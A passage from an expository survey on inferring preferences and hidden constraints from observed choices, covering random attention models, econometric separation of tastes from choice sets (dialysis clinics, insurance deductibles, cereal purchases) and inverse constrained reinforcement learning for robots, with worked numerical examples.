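The models so far assume that a person always chooses the same option from the same menu. In *A Random Attention Model*, Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2020) let the set of options a person considers vary at random while their preferences stay fixed. They assume *monotonic attention*, meaning that removing an option from the menu never lowers the probability that the person considers exactly a given set of the other options. Attention filters are a special case in which the person always considers the same set when given the same menu.

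Write p(a|S) for the probability of choosing a from menu S. Cattaneo and colleagues prove that

if p(a|S) > p(a|S without b), the person prefers a to b.

When the person chooses a from S, they either considered b or didn't. By assumption, removing b can't make the cases where they didn't consider it less common. So if the person chooses a less often after b is removed, they must sometimes have considered b and still chosen a. If removing an option never makes another choice less likely, the observer learns nothing about preferences.

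In one of their examples, an online shopper prefers C to A and A to B. The shopper uses two search engines on devices with different screen sizes, so they don't always see every product. They buy A 50% of the time when all three products are available, but only 15% of the time when B is unavailable. The observer can correctly conclude that the shopper prefers A to B, but learns nothing about C.

The same data also perfectly fit a more specific model, in which each possible set of products has a fixed weight that determines how often the shopper considers it. Under that model, the only ranking that fits is A, then B, then C, which puts the shopper's favourite last. A stronger assumption may let an observer learn more, but it can also lead to a false conclusion that the data give no reason to doubt.

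### Experimental tests

Manzini and Mariotti tested several of these models by asking people to choose from every subset of four payment plans, each paying €48 in instalments over nine months. 102 participants had a chance to receive a plan they had chosen, and another 56 received only a fee for attending. Most people violated the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), but a large majority satisfied Weak WARP. Cycles among pairs were less important than menu effects, in which a person's choice from a larger menu doesn't match their choices from pairs. The categorization model predicted behaviour better than the standard model of rational choice, even after a penalty for allowing more patterns. Rationalization, in its basic form, makes the same predictions as categorization, so it did equally well.

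Freer and Nosratabadi (2023), in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, tested attention filters on an earlier experiment with 113 students in Japan. Each student saw 20 menus, drawn from ten ways of receiving 2,400 yen in instalments. (Their test allows for missing menus. Earlier tests of such theories could wrongly report that an incomplete record was consistent, as de Clippel and Rozen (2021), in *Bounded rationality and limited data sets*, point out.)

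All the students' choices fitted an attention filter, but so did 88% to 96% of simulated random choices, depending on how the simulation worked. For 63% of the students, the observer could recover no preferences at all. Freer and Nosratabadi then added the assumption that each student considered at least a certain number of options on every menu, or the whole menu if it was smaller:

| Minimum number of options considered | Students who pass | Random choosers who pass | Average share of preferences recovered |
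|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 88–96% | About 2% |
| 2 | 99% | 35–46% | 20% |
| 3 | 88% | 17–24% | 35% |
| 4 | 69% | 1–2% | 44% |
| 8 (every option) | 34% | 0% | 63% |

The last column gives the share of the 45 possible comparisons between the ten plans. Requiring students to consider at least two options excluded almost no students, but it made the test much harder for random choosers to pass and revealed far more about preferences.

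Neither experiment involved an obvious norm, and an assumption that works for inattention may not work for rules. An observer can reasonably assume that a student looking at two payment plans notices both. But an observer who assumes that the dinner guest has at least two permitted options must conclude that she was free to take the only apple in the basket and left it because she didn't want it. That assumption excludes Sen's rule before the observer has looked at any of her choices.

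## Separating tastes from hidden choice sets in econometrics

An observer who watches one dinner guest choose from several baskets can learn from how her choices change with the menu. Econometricians rarely have such a record. They usually see thousands of people who each choose once or a few times from what looks like the same menu. People differ both in what they want and in what they may choose, so the analyst has to infer both differences from the same set of choices.

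### One share, several explanations

Suppose 30% of the households in a suburb mow their lawns on a sunny Sunday. Some of the others would rather rest, and some would like to mow but think it is wrong to make a noise on a Sunday. A household's choice set is therefore either {rest} or {mow, rest}. Manski's formula, which sums over every choice set a person might have, becomes

Pr(mow) = Pr(mow from {rest}) × Pr({rest}) + Pr(mow from {mow, rest}) × Pr({mow, rest}).

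Nobody can mow from {rest}, so the first term is zero. The share that mow is the share of households that feel free to mow, multiplied by the share of those households that want to. Many combinations give 30%:

| Households that feel free to mow | Share of free households that want to | Households that mow |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 30% | 100% | 30% |

In the top row, people dislike mowing on Sundays. In the bottom row, a norm stops seven households in ten, and the rest mow. Statisticians call a sum like Manski's a *mixture* because it blends groups that the analyst cannot see separately. Counting more households would not show which row is correct.

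### Two shifters

Agarwal and Somaini's study of dialysis clinics shows that preferences can be separated from hidden choice sets using two *shifters*, one observed variable that affects only preferences and another that affects only choice sets.

In their model, patient i's utility from clinic j is

v_ij = u_j(d_i, ω_i) − g_j(d_i, y_ij).

Here d_i is what the analyst knows about the patient, such as age and insurance, and ω_i is everything relevant that the analyst doesn't know. The preference shifter, y_ij, is the distance from the patient's home to the clinic. The clinic accepts the patient if

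z_ij < π_j(d_i, ω_i),

where the choice-set shifter, z_ij, is how busy the clinic is, and π_j is the level at which it would start to refuse this patient. Patients go to the clinic they like best among those that accept them, or to an outside option that is always available.

The main assumption is that, among patients with the same known characteristics d_i, the unknown characteristics ω_i are distributed independently of distances and caseloads. For example, patients who start dialysis when a clinic is busy must not differ systematically in ω_i from those who start when it is quiet. Tastes and acceptance can still be related, since ω_i affects both, so a clinic might refuse exactly the patients who want it most.

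The argument is easiest to follow in a town with one clinic. Measure each patient's liking for the clinic by the furthest they would travel to it, and suppose the analyst observes these shares of patients using it:

| Distance from the clinic | Normal caseload | Five patients above normal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 miles | 60% | 50% |
| 5 miles | 52% | 45% |

Among people who live 4 miles away, the extra caseload cuts the share by 10 percentage points. Those 10 points are people who would travel more than 4 miles and whom the clinic accepts at its normal caseload but not at the higher one. Among people who live 5 miles away, the share falls by 7 points, and those are people who would travel more than 5 miles and whom the clinic refuses only at the higher caseload. Independence means the two neighbourhoods contain the same mix of patients, so the 3-point difference must be people who would travel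 between 4 and 5 miles and whom the clinic refuses only at the higher caseload.

The analyst can build up the joint distribution of tastes and acceptance limits by repeating this calculation with smaller steps and at other distances and caseloads. Agarwal and Somaini extend the argument to many clinics by adding one clinic at a time. The result covers only the range over which the shifters vary. If the clinic is never quiet enough to accept a certain kind of patient, the analyst can't learn how far such patients would travel.

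By the same reasoning, the analyst needs both shifters. Suppose the caseload never changes and the clinic refuses half of all patients. Even if distance varied without limit, only the accepted half would respond to it. The others go elsewhere whether the clinic is next door or 50 miles away, so their choices don't show how much they would have liked it. If caseload varies but everyone lives 4 miles away, patients who won't travel that far never use the clinic, and the analyst can't learn whether it would have accepted them. The analyst learns only that those who do use it would travel more than 4 miles.

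One might hope to manage without a choice-set shifter, because an analyst can test the claim that everyone is free to choose any clinic. If that claim is true, the analyst can recover preferences either from the share of patients at a given clinic or from the share who choose the outside option, and the two answers must agree. Agarwal and Somaini prove that this is not enough to separate preferences from hidden choice sets. Whenever some patients lack some options, they can construct a different combination of preferences and choice sets that produces exactly the same shares. An analyst might therefore find that hidden constraints exist without being able to work out what people want. (Varied rewards play a similar role when machines infer constraints from demonstrations.)

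### Dialysis in California

Dialysis suits this method because most patients need several hours of treatment three times a week, so they care a great deal about distance. Medicare, the American public health insurer, covers nearly everyone with kidney failure, so prices do little to limit demand.

A good choice-set shifter was harder to find. The number of patients at a clinic was unsuitable because, over the years, a clinic was slightly more likely to take a new patient when it already had more patients, probably because growing clinics have more of both. Agarwal and Somaini therefore estimated a target caseload for each clinic on each day and used the excess over that target as the shifter. Each patient above the target was associated with a wait about 1.6% longer before the next new patient started. Patients also travelled further when the clinics near them were unusually full.

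The main threat to this shifter is that patients may dislike crowded clinics, in which case a high caseload would change their preferences as well as their choice sets. Agarwal and Somaini respond that patients who expect to attend a clinic for years should care about lasting crowding, whereas the caseload measure captures brief fluctuations. A clinic's excess caseload in one year has a correlation of only 0.06 with its excess in the next. Busy clinics might also make patients wait instead of refusing them, but Agarwal and Somaini think this unlikely because a delay of even a few days can be dangerous.

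With this many clinics, Manski's sum has too many terms to compute, so Agarwal and Somaini used a Gibbs sampler, an algorithm that alternates between two easier problems. It takes a guess about which clinics would accept a patient and draws utilities that fit the patient's choice. Under those utilities, any clinic the patient prefers to the chosen one must have refused them, so the algorithm draws acceptance decisions that include those refusals. After many rounds, the draws settle into a distribution that the analyst can use to estimate both preferences and acceptance rules.

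This model estimates that a patient's first-choice clinic accepts them 59.1% of the time. The estimates also describe admission rules that the researchers never saw in writing. For example, clinics were more likely to accept patients with private insurance or a privately run Medicare plan. Agarwal and Somaini say that explaining why a clinic refuses someone would take further assumptions.

Ignoring refusals makes the largest clinics look too desirable, and it makes patients' individual tastes look about 12% more varied than they are. Agarwal and Somaini found that adding caseload to the utility function, as if patients disliked busy clinics, did little to correct the bias. Adding it also implies that patients who have a place become worse off as the clinic fills up, whereas in Agarwal and Somaini's preferred model a high caseload only makes it harder to get in.

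Their results also show that an analyst should not use people's response to an option becoming less attractive to forecast their response to a ban on it. A clinic that becomes less convenient loses patients who only just preferred it, while one that becomes stricter about whom it accepts can lose patients who much preferred it, and the two groups may go to different clinics instead. Patients who left an independent clinic because it had become less attractive were usually more likely to go to one of the two largest chains than were patients whom the clinic had turned away.

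### Settling for bounds

An analyst with no believable shifters can aim for a range of answers. In *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, Molinari (2020) describes a research programme of starting with what the data alone imply, then adding assumptions and reporting how much each one narrows the range. Molinari quotes a 1950 warning by Koopmans and Reiersøl against choosing a model because it makes the quantity of interest identifiable.

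Barseghyan and colleagues take this approach to hidden choice sets. As in the example of the newcomer and the lifts, they assume only that everyone has at least a known number of options. For a population, this implies an inequality for each group of options: the share of people who choose from the group can't exceed the share who could have chosen from it under this assumption.

If 70% of commuters take the train, and every commuter can use at least two of the train, the bus and a bicycle, then at least 70% rank the train first or second. But the train may be nobody's favourite, because every passenger might prefer a bus that doesn't serve their street. The analyst can learn more if theory limits which rankings are possible.

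Car insurance provides such a limit. Households choose a deductible, the part of any claim they pay themselves, and a lower deductible costs more. Barseghyan and colleagues assume that, given the prices and the chance of a claim, a household's ranking of deductibles depends only on how much it dislikes risk. They also assume that every household chose from at least three deductibles.

To learn about the choice sets, they also assume that the number of deductibles a household can choose from doesn't depend on its unobserved attitude to risk. Suppose 40% of households would like a certain deductible best, but only 8% choose it. Any household with the full menu chooses its favourite, so 40% of the share with the full menu can't exceed 8%, which means that at most 20% of households have the full menu.

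Using this reasoning, Barseghyan and colleagues found that the deductibles chosen by more than three in four households can be explained only if those households had limited choice sets. The company may not have quoted every deductible to every household, or households without savings may have dismissed the high ones. The data are also consistent with low average risk aversion, with at least a quarter of households almost indifferent to risk. Earlier studies had reported levels of risk aversion that seemed implausibly high.

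This method has a serious drawback for norms that leave people only one option, as the Sunday norm does. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (2019) points out that such choice sets can explain any pattern of choices if nothing limits them. Barseghyan and colleagues note that an analyst can still draw conclusions about tastes by assuming a limit on how common these choice sets are. If at most 20% of households in the suburb feel bound by the norm, then between 30% and 50% want to mow, since 30% do mow and up to another 20% may want to but feel they can't.

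### Watching the same people again

The analyst could also watch the same households on more than one Sunday. Suppose every household feels free to mow and has a 30% chance of wanting to on any given Sunday. Then 9% will mow on both of two Sundays. If only half feel free, but each of those households has a 60% chance of wanting to, then 18% will mow on both. The two explanations predict the same share on one Sunday but different shares over two.

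Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, turn this idea into a general method. If many people buy a brand now and then, they probably all consider it but usually prefer something else. If a few people buy it nearly every time, few probably consider it, but those who do like it. The method doesn't need a shifter, and it lets people with different choice sets have different tastes. It requires at least three choices by each person and makes three main assumptions:

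- Each person's choice set stays the same throughout.
- Among people with the same choice set and observed characteristics, what someone wants on one occasion does not help predict what they want on another.
- People have some chance of choosing every option in their choice set.

The number of choices the analyst must observe per person depends on how many different choice sets occur in the population. With two options, the possible sets are {A}, {B} and {A, B}. Three choices per person are enough if only two of these sets occur, but the analyst needs five if all three do. With three choices, the method has to tell the sets apart using one choice at a time, and a single choice has only two possible outcomes, too few to separate three sets. With five, it can use pairs of choices, which have four possible outcomes.

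For Y options, 2Y + 1 choices per person are always enough, so 11 purchases per person are enough for five brands. Fewer are enough if people's choice sets follow a simple pattern. Three choices are enough when the sets are nested, as when someone with a bicycle can reach every restaurant that a pedestrian can, and someone with a car can reach all of those and more.

Aguiar and Kashaev applied the method to three consecutive cereal purchases by each of 47,509 American households. They grouped cereals into five brands, counting store brands as one and all smaller makers as another. They allowed at most five choice sets in each local market, and estimated that about 40% of households considered all five brands and about 16% considered only one.

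Ignoring these differences misrepresented how people respond to prices. When Aguiar and Kashaev assumed that everyone considered every brand, they estimated a price coefficient of −16.11, where a more negative number means that buyers are more sensitive to price. The coefficient was −5.84 for households that did consider every brand and −56.46 for those that considered every brand except Quaker.

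The assumption about wants is the hardest to accept when the method is applied to norms. A household that always loves one brand makes the same three purchases as a household that never looks at the others, and the method attributes both records to a limited choice set. Likewise, neither a household that hates mowing nor one that obeys a rule against it will mow on Sundays. Aguiar and Kashaev's extension lets each choice depend on the previous one if there are at least five choices per person, but it doesn't allow for permanent differences in taste among people with the same choice set. Repeated choices can therefore show who never mows, but not whether a rule is the reason.

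### When responses to price are lopsided

*What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) uses a symmetry in how people respond to prices. Suppose everyone considers both tea and coffee. If the price of tea rises slightly, some tea drinkers who only just preferred it switch to coffee. If the price of coffee rises by the same amount instead, some coffee drinkers who only just preferred it switch to tea. In standard models, these two flows are equally large.

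The flows can differ if prices also affect what people consider. Imagine customers who stay on their current insurance plan without considering others unless something prompts them to. If their plan's price rises, some of them look at its rivals. If a rival becomes cheaper, customers who aren't looking don't notice. Customers therefore respond more to a rise in the price of their own plan than to an equal fall in all the other prices.

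The size of the gap reveals how much attention has changed. Let μ be the probability that a customer is awake, and suppose it depends only on the price of the current plan. If s is a rival's market share, then

effect of the current plan's price on s − effect of the rival's price on the current plan's share = s × (proportional change in μ).

Suppose a £1 rise in the current plan's price increases a rival's share by 0.5 percentage points, while a £1 rise in the rival's price increases the current plan's share by 0.3 points. If the rival has 20% of the market, the gap of 0.2 points is 1% of its share, so the rise in the current plan's price made customers 1% more likely to be paying attention. The analyst could also find the level of attention by adding up such changes until the price is so high that every customer must be paying attention.

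Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested their approach in a laboratory, where participants chose from limited subsets of ten goods. Using only these choices, the researchers accurately recovered the participants' preferences and the probability that each good was available.

They then studied Medicare's prescription drug plans, where more than 90% of people stay with the same plan from year to year. They asked whether the government should move people automatically to cheaper plans and let them opt out. If people stay because switching is a burden, they will opt out, but if they stay because they aren't paying attention, the policy could help them. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl estimate that moving everyone would have almost no benefit on average, but that moving only those who would save at least $300 would have large benefits.

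This method needs no shifters or repeated choices, but it does need a specific model of how people come to consider an option, and the symmetry must hold when everyone considers every option. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (Bhattacharya and Martin, 2026) shows that the symmetry can fail even then. In its example, money left over after a purchase is worth 1 + λ times as much to people who buy good 1 as to people who buy good 2. If λ is 0.5, a rise in the price of good 1 moves 50% more people to good 2 than the same rise in the price of good 2 moves to good 1. An analyst who assumed symmetry would attribute this difference to hidden choice sets, although everyone in the example considers every option.

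Testing for asymmetry can also miss a norm that limits people's choices. Bhattacharya and Martin show that if leftover money is worth the same whatever people buy, responses are symmetric even when choice sets are limited, as long as prices don't change those sets. For example, people who think Sunday mowing is wrong probably won't change their minds when petrol becomes cheaper, so their rule produces no asymmetry.

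### Questions that don't need the separation

Bhattacharya and Martin also prove that an analyst can redescribe any such stable limits on choice as preferences. This extends the as-if preference for a single rule-follower to a whole population with varied tastes and rules. Some economists do something similar for convenience. *Estimating Welfare Effects in a Nonparametric Choice Model* (Kamat and Norris, 2020), which studies school vouchers in Washington, DC, sets a pupil's utility from a school to minus infinity if the school would not admit that pupil.

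The redescription is harmless for some purposes. Britain has taxed private school fees at 20% since January 2025, and an economist may want to know how much money would compensate families for the tax. Suppose it raises one school's fee by £3,000. According to Bhattacharya and Martin's formula, the share of families who would need more than £1,000 in compensation is the share who would still choose the school if its fee and their income both rose by £1,000. The extra income would cover the higher fee at that school, or leave them with £1,000 more to spend if they chose any other. If they still choose the taxed school, £1,000 isn't enough to compensate them for the full £3,000 rise.

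The economist needs to know how families choose at the relevant fees and incomes, and must assume that the tax doesn't change which schools they consider. The economist doesn't need to know which schools those are, because each family's choice already reflects that. The method does not forecast what would happen if a school dropped an admissions rule, because that would change the choice sets.

Bhattacharya and Martin identify one situation in which the two descriptions can be distinguished. If a subsidy is so large that almost anyone who could choose an option would choose it, the share who do so is close to the share who could. Suppose the council offered each household in the suburb £10,000 to mow on a Sunday, and half still refused. It would be hard to believe that they all hated mowing that much. As with the bus lane, though, the analyst has to assume that people keep following the norm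 even when the stakes are high.

### Shifters for a norm

To apply Agarwal and Somaini's method to the suburb, an analyst would need one variable that changes whether the norm applies without changing how much people want to mow, and another that does the reverse. The first might be a border between districts, if only one district has a rule against mowing on Sundays. The second might be rain, since it makes the grass grow and gives people more reason to mow.

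Suppose the analyst observes these shares of households mowing:

| District | Sunday after a dry week | Sunday after a rainy week |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 40% | 60% |
| Rule against Sunday mowing | 10% | 12% |

Households' behaviour in the district without a rule shows their tastes. There, 40% are keen enough to mow after a dry week, another 20% mow only after rain, and 40% mow in neither week. If tastes are the same across the border, only a quarter of the keen households in the district with the rule ignore it (10 out of 40). After rain, another 2% of households in that district mow, so a tenth of the less keen households ignore the rule (2 out of 20). The analyst can't tell whether the remaining 40% would obey the rule, because they don't want to mow anyway.

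These conclusions depend on the border changing only the rule and the rain changing only tastes. Either assumption could fail, as could those behind other possible shifters:

| Possible shifter | What it should change | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| A district border | Whether the rule applies | People who like quiet Sundays move to the quiet district |
| The date a rule starts | Whether the rule applies | The announcement persuades people that mowing is inconsiderate |
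| A rainy week | The wish to mow | Neighbours excuse Sunday mowing when the grass is long |
| A payment for mowing | The wish to mow | People take the payment as permission |

Econometricians have a similar doubt about whether advertising only makes people aware of a product or also changes their tastes. Aguiar and Kashaev suggest that advertising can often serve as a choice-set shifter, because it raises awareness without changing tastes. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl are less sure, and describe such assumptions as often questionable. The same doubt applies to a "No mowing on Sundays" sign, since people learn the rule from it and may also come to think worse of mowing.

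Norms are also hard to infer because living under a rule may change what people want. Agarwal and Somaini's independence assumption excludes this effect, although it allows the households that like quiet to be the same ones that obey the rule. Suppose that, after years of quiet Sundays, only 20% of households in the district with the rule would still want to mow after a dry week, compared with 40% across the border. The 10% who do mow are then half of the keen households there, so the other half obey the rule. An analyst who assumed equal tastes on both sides of the border would wrongly conclude that three-quarters of keen households obey it.

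The dialysis study suggests a partial remedy, which is to use changes too brief to alter tastes. If the district suspended its rule for one Sunday, households that had obeyed it but were still keen to mow could do so that day, while those that had come to love the quiet would still rest. But some households might not hear about the suspension, and others might still feel that mowing was wrong.

An analyst can sometimes test whether a shifter leaves tastes alone. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) reports an experiment that varied how hard it was to consider the options. What people considered changed, but the researchers could not reject the hypothesis that preferences stayed the same. This is encouraging for shifters that act on attention, but an experiment is far too short to show how decades of quiet Sundays affect people's tastes.

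For the suburb, the analyst could compare people from both districts in a holiday village that has no rule. If they mow equally often there, the border has probably not changed their tastes. If people from the quiet district mow less, their tastes may have changed, or they may still be following the rule from home.

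## How machines learn constraints from demonstrations

An analyst studying the suburb needs two shifters because she knows neither the households' tastes nor their rules. Engineers who want a machine to infer constraints usually assume the reward is known, so the machine only has to infer the permitted set.

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate how much it helps to know the reward. An agent earns more reward the sooner it reaches a goal, and the quickest route crosses the lower of two bridges. An expert takes the upper bridge because a lion is sitting on the lower one. A learner that knows the reward, but not about the lion, can see that the expert gave up reward and conclude that the lower bridge is off limits. Without knowing the reward, it could just as well conclude that the expert likes the upper bridge.

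Anwar and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that most tasks have the form "do this while not doing these other things", and that the first part is often easy to write down. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) makes the same assumption for simplicity, because it is hard to tell whether an expert is obeying a constraint, maximizing a reward or both. Under this assumption, mistakes about the reward can lead the learner to infer false constraints. For example, if the expert took the upper bridge for the view, the learner would still infer that the lower one was forbidden.

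### Finding the most likely constraint

People sometimes take a worse route through carelessness, so a single detour doesn't prove that a rule exists. A learner needs a model of how often experts do worse than they could. Scobee and Sastry use the *maximum entropy* model, in which the probability of a route rises exponentially with its reward R:

Pr(route) = e^(βR) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^(βR) over all permitted routes. The number β describes how reliable the expert is. At zero the expert picks at random, and at very high values the expert almost always picks the best route. A ban removes a route from Z, which makes every remaining route more likely.

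Suppose three routes have rewards of 0, −1 and −2, β is 1, and an expert takes the second route five times out of five.

| Banned routes | Z | Chance of taking the second route once | Chance of taking it five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.503 | 24% | 0.0009 |
| Third | 1.368 | 27% | 0.0014 |
| First | 0.503 | 73% | 0.21 |
| First and third | 0.368 | 100% | 1 |

Banning the first route makes the demonstrations over 200 times more likely, whereas banning only the third makes little difference. This is because the unconstrained model assigned a 67% probability to the expert taking the first route and only 9% to the third. In general, the most likely constraint is the one that rules out the largest share of the behaviour the unconstrained model predicts, without ruling out anything the expert did.

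The last row shows the weakness of this principle. Banning an unused route always makes the demonstrations more likely, so a learner that only maximizes likelihood will ban everything the expert didn't do. But once the first route is banned, the demonstrations are only weak evidence that the third is banned too, because an expert who was free to take it would still have about a one in five chance of choosing the second route all five times.

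Scobee and Sastry therefore add bans one at a time and stop when the next one would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's predictions match the observed frequencies and grows as they differ more. In the example, the divergence is 1.41 with no ban, 0.31 with the first route banned and 0 with both banned, so the first ban improves the fit by 1.09 and the second by 0.31. A learner with a threshold of 0.5 would stop after the first ban, but with the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry chose for their own experiments, it would wrongly add the second.

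The answer also depends on β. If β is 3, an expert who is free to take the third route will rarely do so, and banning it improves the fit by only 0.05, so a threshold of 0.1 now gives the right answer. A learner that underestimates how careful experts are will mistake their good choices for obedience to a rule.

This stopping rule also depends only on relative frequencies, so fifty trips by the second route count the same as five. But if β is 1 and only the first route is banned, the chance of fifty such trips in a row is about one in six million, so seeing them is strong evidence that the third route is banned too.

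A real map has too many routes to list. Scobee and Sastry consider only bans on a single state, a single action or a single feature of the environment, and calculate what share of the expected routes each ban would remove. Their algorithm picks the ban that removes the largest share without ruling out any demonstration, then recalculates and repeats. Finding the best combination of bans would be computationally hard, but they prove that their algorithm always removes at least 63% as much expected behaviour as the best combination of the same size.

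In a test on a simulated nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found most of the true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so hardly any agent would have made that move even without the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, it could match the data closely, but only by adding many false bans.

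Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They learned the reward from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle, much as the analyst learned tastes from the district with no rule against mowing. The algorithm then inferred that something was blocking the middle of the floor. It also banned three clear squares, and it did not ban some of the obstacle's squares because its earlier bans already made people unlikely to reach them.

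### Learning in rounds

Scobee and Sastry's method needs a finite list of states and an exact model of how actions change them. This makes it hard to apply to robots, whose joints can take any angle and whose movements engineers may have no equations for. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of bans with a neural network that scores each state–action pair between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). A path's score is the product of its steps' scores, so one bad step is enough to make it low. For example, a path whose steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.081.

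Training alternates between two updates:

1. *Policy update.* The learner trains a policy to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint.
2. *Constraint update.* It compares the policy's paths with the expert's, lowers the scores of steps that are typical of the policy, and raises the scores of steps that are typical of the expert.

The learner repeats these updates until the policy behaves like the expert. Researchers call this *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*, and the loop is still the standard design. In the three-route example, a policy that always maximizes reward takes the first route in the first round. The expert never does, so the learner bans it. In the second round, the policy takes the second route, as the expert does, and training ends. The learner never considers banning the third route, because the policy never tries it.

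Anwar and colleagues' policy keeps some randomness, as the maximum entropy model requires, so it would sometimes take the third route, and the learner would then lower that route's score. To counter this, they add a penalty for low scores. Like the stopping rule, the penalty favours the smallest constraint that explains the demonstrations.

The loop has two practical problems. First, each policy update is a full round of reinforcement learning, which is slow. Anwar and colleagues therefore update the constraint several times using the same paths, and correct for those paths having come from an older policy. Second, a policy soon shares many steps with the expert, such as the approach to the bridge, and training then pushes the same scores up and down at once. Gaurav and colleagues give less weight to paths that already look like the expert's. According to Liu and colleagues, Peng and Billard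 proposed in 2024 to first identify the steps that are reliably infeasible, and only then train the network.

A learner could infer one combined reward, with the penalties already subtracted, instead of a separate constraint. Liu and colleagues discuss a 2024 study by Hugessen and colleagues that explored this approach, and report that it makes training more stable. But the combined reward only discourages violations rather than forbidding them, so it can fail as the penalty on the shortcut did when the detour became less attractive.

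Other work since 2020 has changed parts of the loop. Some methods estimate a range of possible constraints instead of one. For example, *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a learner that takes a required confidence level and returns a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the real one.

In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) use the loop to build a safety filter. The filter passes on a controller's commands unless they would lead somewhere unsafe, in which case it substitutes the closest safe command. In four simulated tasks, including steering a car around an obstacle and flying a quadrotor, their filter performed about as well as one trained on the correct safety labels. They rely on a proof by Qadri and colleagues that, under certain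 conditions, an ideal version of the loop learns to avoid both failures and every state from which failure is inevitable, such as driving towards a wall at 100 km/h from five metres away.

### Hard and soft constraints

Write c(s, a) for the cost of taking action a in state s. A *hard constraint* applies to every step of every path:

c(s_t, a_t) ≤ 0 at every time t.

A *soft constraint* limits the expected total to a budget b:

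E[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ b,

where γ is a number, at most 1, that makes later costs count for less.

Gaurav and colleagues illustrate the difference between hard and soft constraints with the rule "do not use more than 3 units of energy". Suppose a robot makes three trips, which use 2, 2 and 5 units. The third trip breaks the hard version of the rule, but the soft version allows it because the average is 3. In a later thesis, *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations*, Gaurav (2025) also studies *probabilistic constraints*, which limit how often a total may exceed the threshold. If at most one trip in ten were allowed to use more than 3 units, this robot would break the rule, because one of its three trips used 5.

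If costs are never negative, a soft constraint with a budget of zero becomes a hard one, because a single step with a positive cost would push the average above zero. The norm "never take the front lift" is a hard constraint, while "don't make a habit of taking it" is a soft one, so an occasional trip breaches only the first.

To learn a soft constraint, Gaurav and colleagues keep every policy the learner has found so far. Write J(π, c) for a policy's expected total cost. In the policy update, the learner finds the policy with the highest reward whose cost is within the budget, and adds it to the collection. In the constraint update, it chooses the cost function that solves

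maximize over c: the smallest J(π, c) among the policies collected, subject to J(expert, c) ≤ b.

In words, it makes even the cheapest of its own policies as expensive as possible while keeping the expert within budget. Any policy that goes over the budget is no longer allowed, so the learner has to find another. Gaurav and colleagues prove that this process ends with a policy that behaves like the expert, as long as no other policy earns the same reward as the expert's. (Matching the behaviour does not guarantee that the constraint is the true one, since several constraints can produce the same behaviour.)

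The implemented version raises the average cost of a weighted mixture of the policies instead of the lowest cost among them. This is easier to compute but loses the guarantee. The paper reports that it still converged in experiments, which included recordings of real highway driving.

Hard constraints are awkward when actions have uncertain outcomes. A robot on a slippery floor, for example, can rarely reduce the chance of a breach to zero. Liu and colleagues describe a solution, published by McPherson and colleagues in 2021, that permits an action if its chance of leading to a forbidden state is below some threshold. The learner infers both the threshold and the forbidden states. For the driver who is unsure whether a bus lane is in force, the threshold sets how much risk of a breach is acceptable, which the rule "never use the bus lane" doesn't specify.

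### Why a constraint shows only where it binds

Control engineers have developed another way to infer constraints, called *constrained inverse optimal control*. They check whether small changes to the expert's path would have earned more reward, instead of comparing the path with alternatives.

Their main tool is the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, or KKT conditions. Suppose an agent maximizes R(x) subject to c(x) ≤ 0. Under mild technical assumptions, the best x must satisfy four conditions for some multiplier λ:

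- *Feasibility*: c(x) ≤ 0.
- *Non-negative multiplier*: λ ≥ 0.
- *Stationarity*: the slope of R(x) − λc(x) is zero.
- *Complementary slackness*: λc(x) = 0.

By complementary slackness, a constraint's multiplier is zero unless the agent is exactly at the limit. So a constraint whose limit the agent has not reached has no effect on the slope of the reward at the agent's choice.

The parking example shows how an observer can use these conditions in reverse. Suppose the observer knows what parking is worth to the driver but not whether there is a time limit. On an ordinary day, x hours are worth 12x − x² pounds and the driver stays for two. At that point extra time is still worth £8 an hour, so stationarity requires λ to be 8. Since λ isn't zero, complementary slackness implies that the limit is exactly two hours, so the observer can infer it from a single stay.

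On a quiet Sunday, x hours are worth 3x − x² pounds and the driver stays for an hour and a half. Extra time is worth nothing by then, so λ is zero. The limit could be an hour and a half or more, or there could be no limit, and watching more quiet Sundays would not show which.

The same reasoning applies to each moment of a robot's path. Where the path runs along the edge of a forbidden area, the robot could have earned more by cutting the corner, so its position reveals where the edge is. The path contains no such evidence about the far side of the area, which the robot never went near. The missing ban in Scobee and Sastry's grid is another example, since the agents had no reason to move up and left.

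This approach needs little data because each binding moment is informative. But it usually requires equations for how the robot moves and a known form for the constraint, such as "stay outside a circle of unknown size". It also needs choices that can vary by small amounts, so it suits choosing a steering angle better than choosing between two lifts.

### Imagined paths instead of unsafe data

Both approaches have a safety weakness. The KKT conditions provide little information about places the expert never went. The loop explores those places, but a policy in training may break the real constraint while exploring them. Some newer methods avoid this by learning from a fixed set of recordings, but someone has to collect those recordings, including some of agents that may have broken the rule.

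Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, fill the gap with imagined paths. Their method is called counterfactual KKT and works as follows:

1. A neural network learns from the expert's recordings how actions change the robot's state.
2. Starting from a state the expert visited, the learner adds random changes to the expert's next 24 actions and uses the network to predict where they would lead. It does this 64 times for each starting point.
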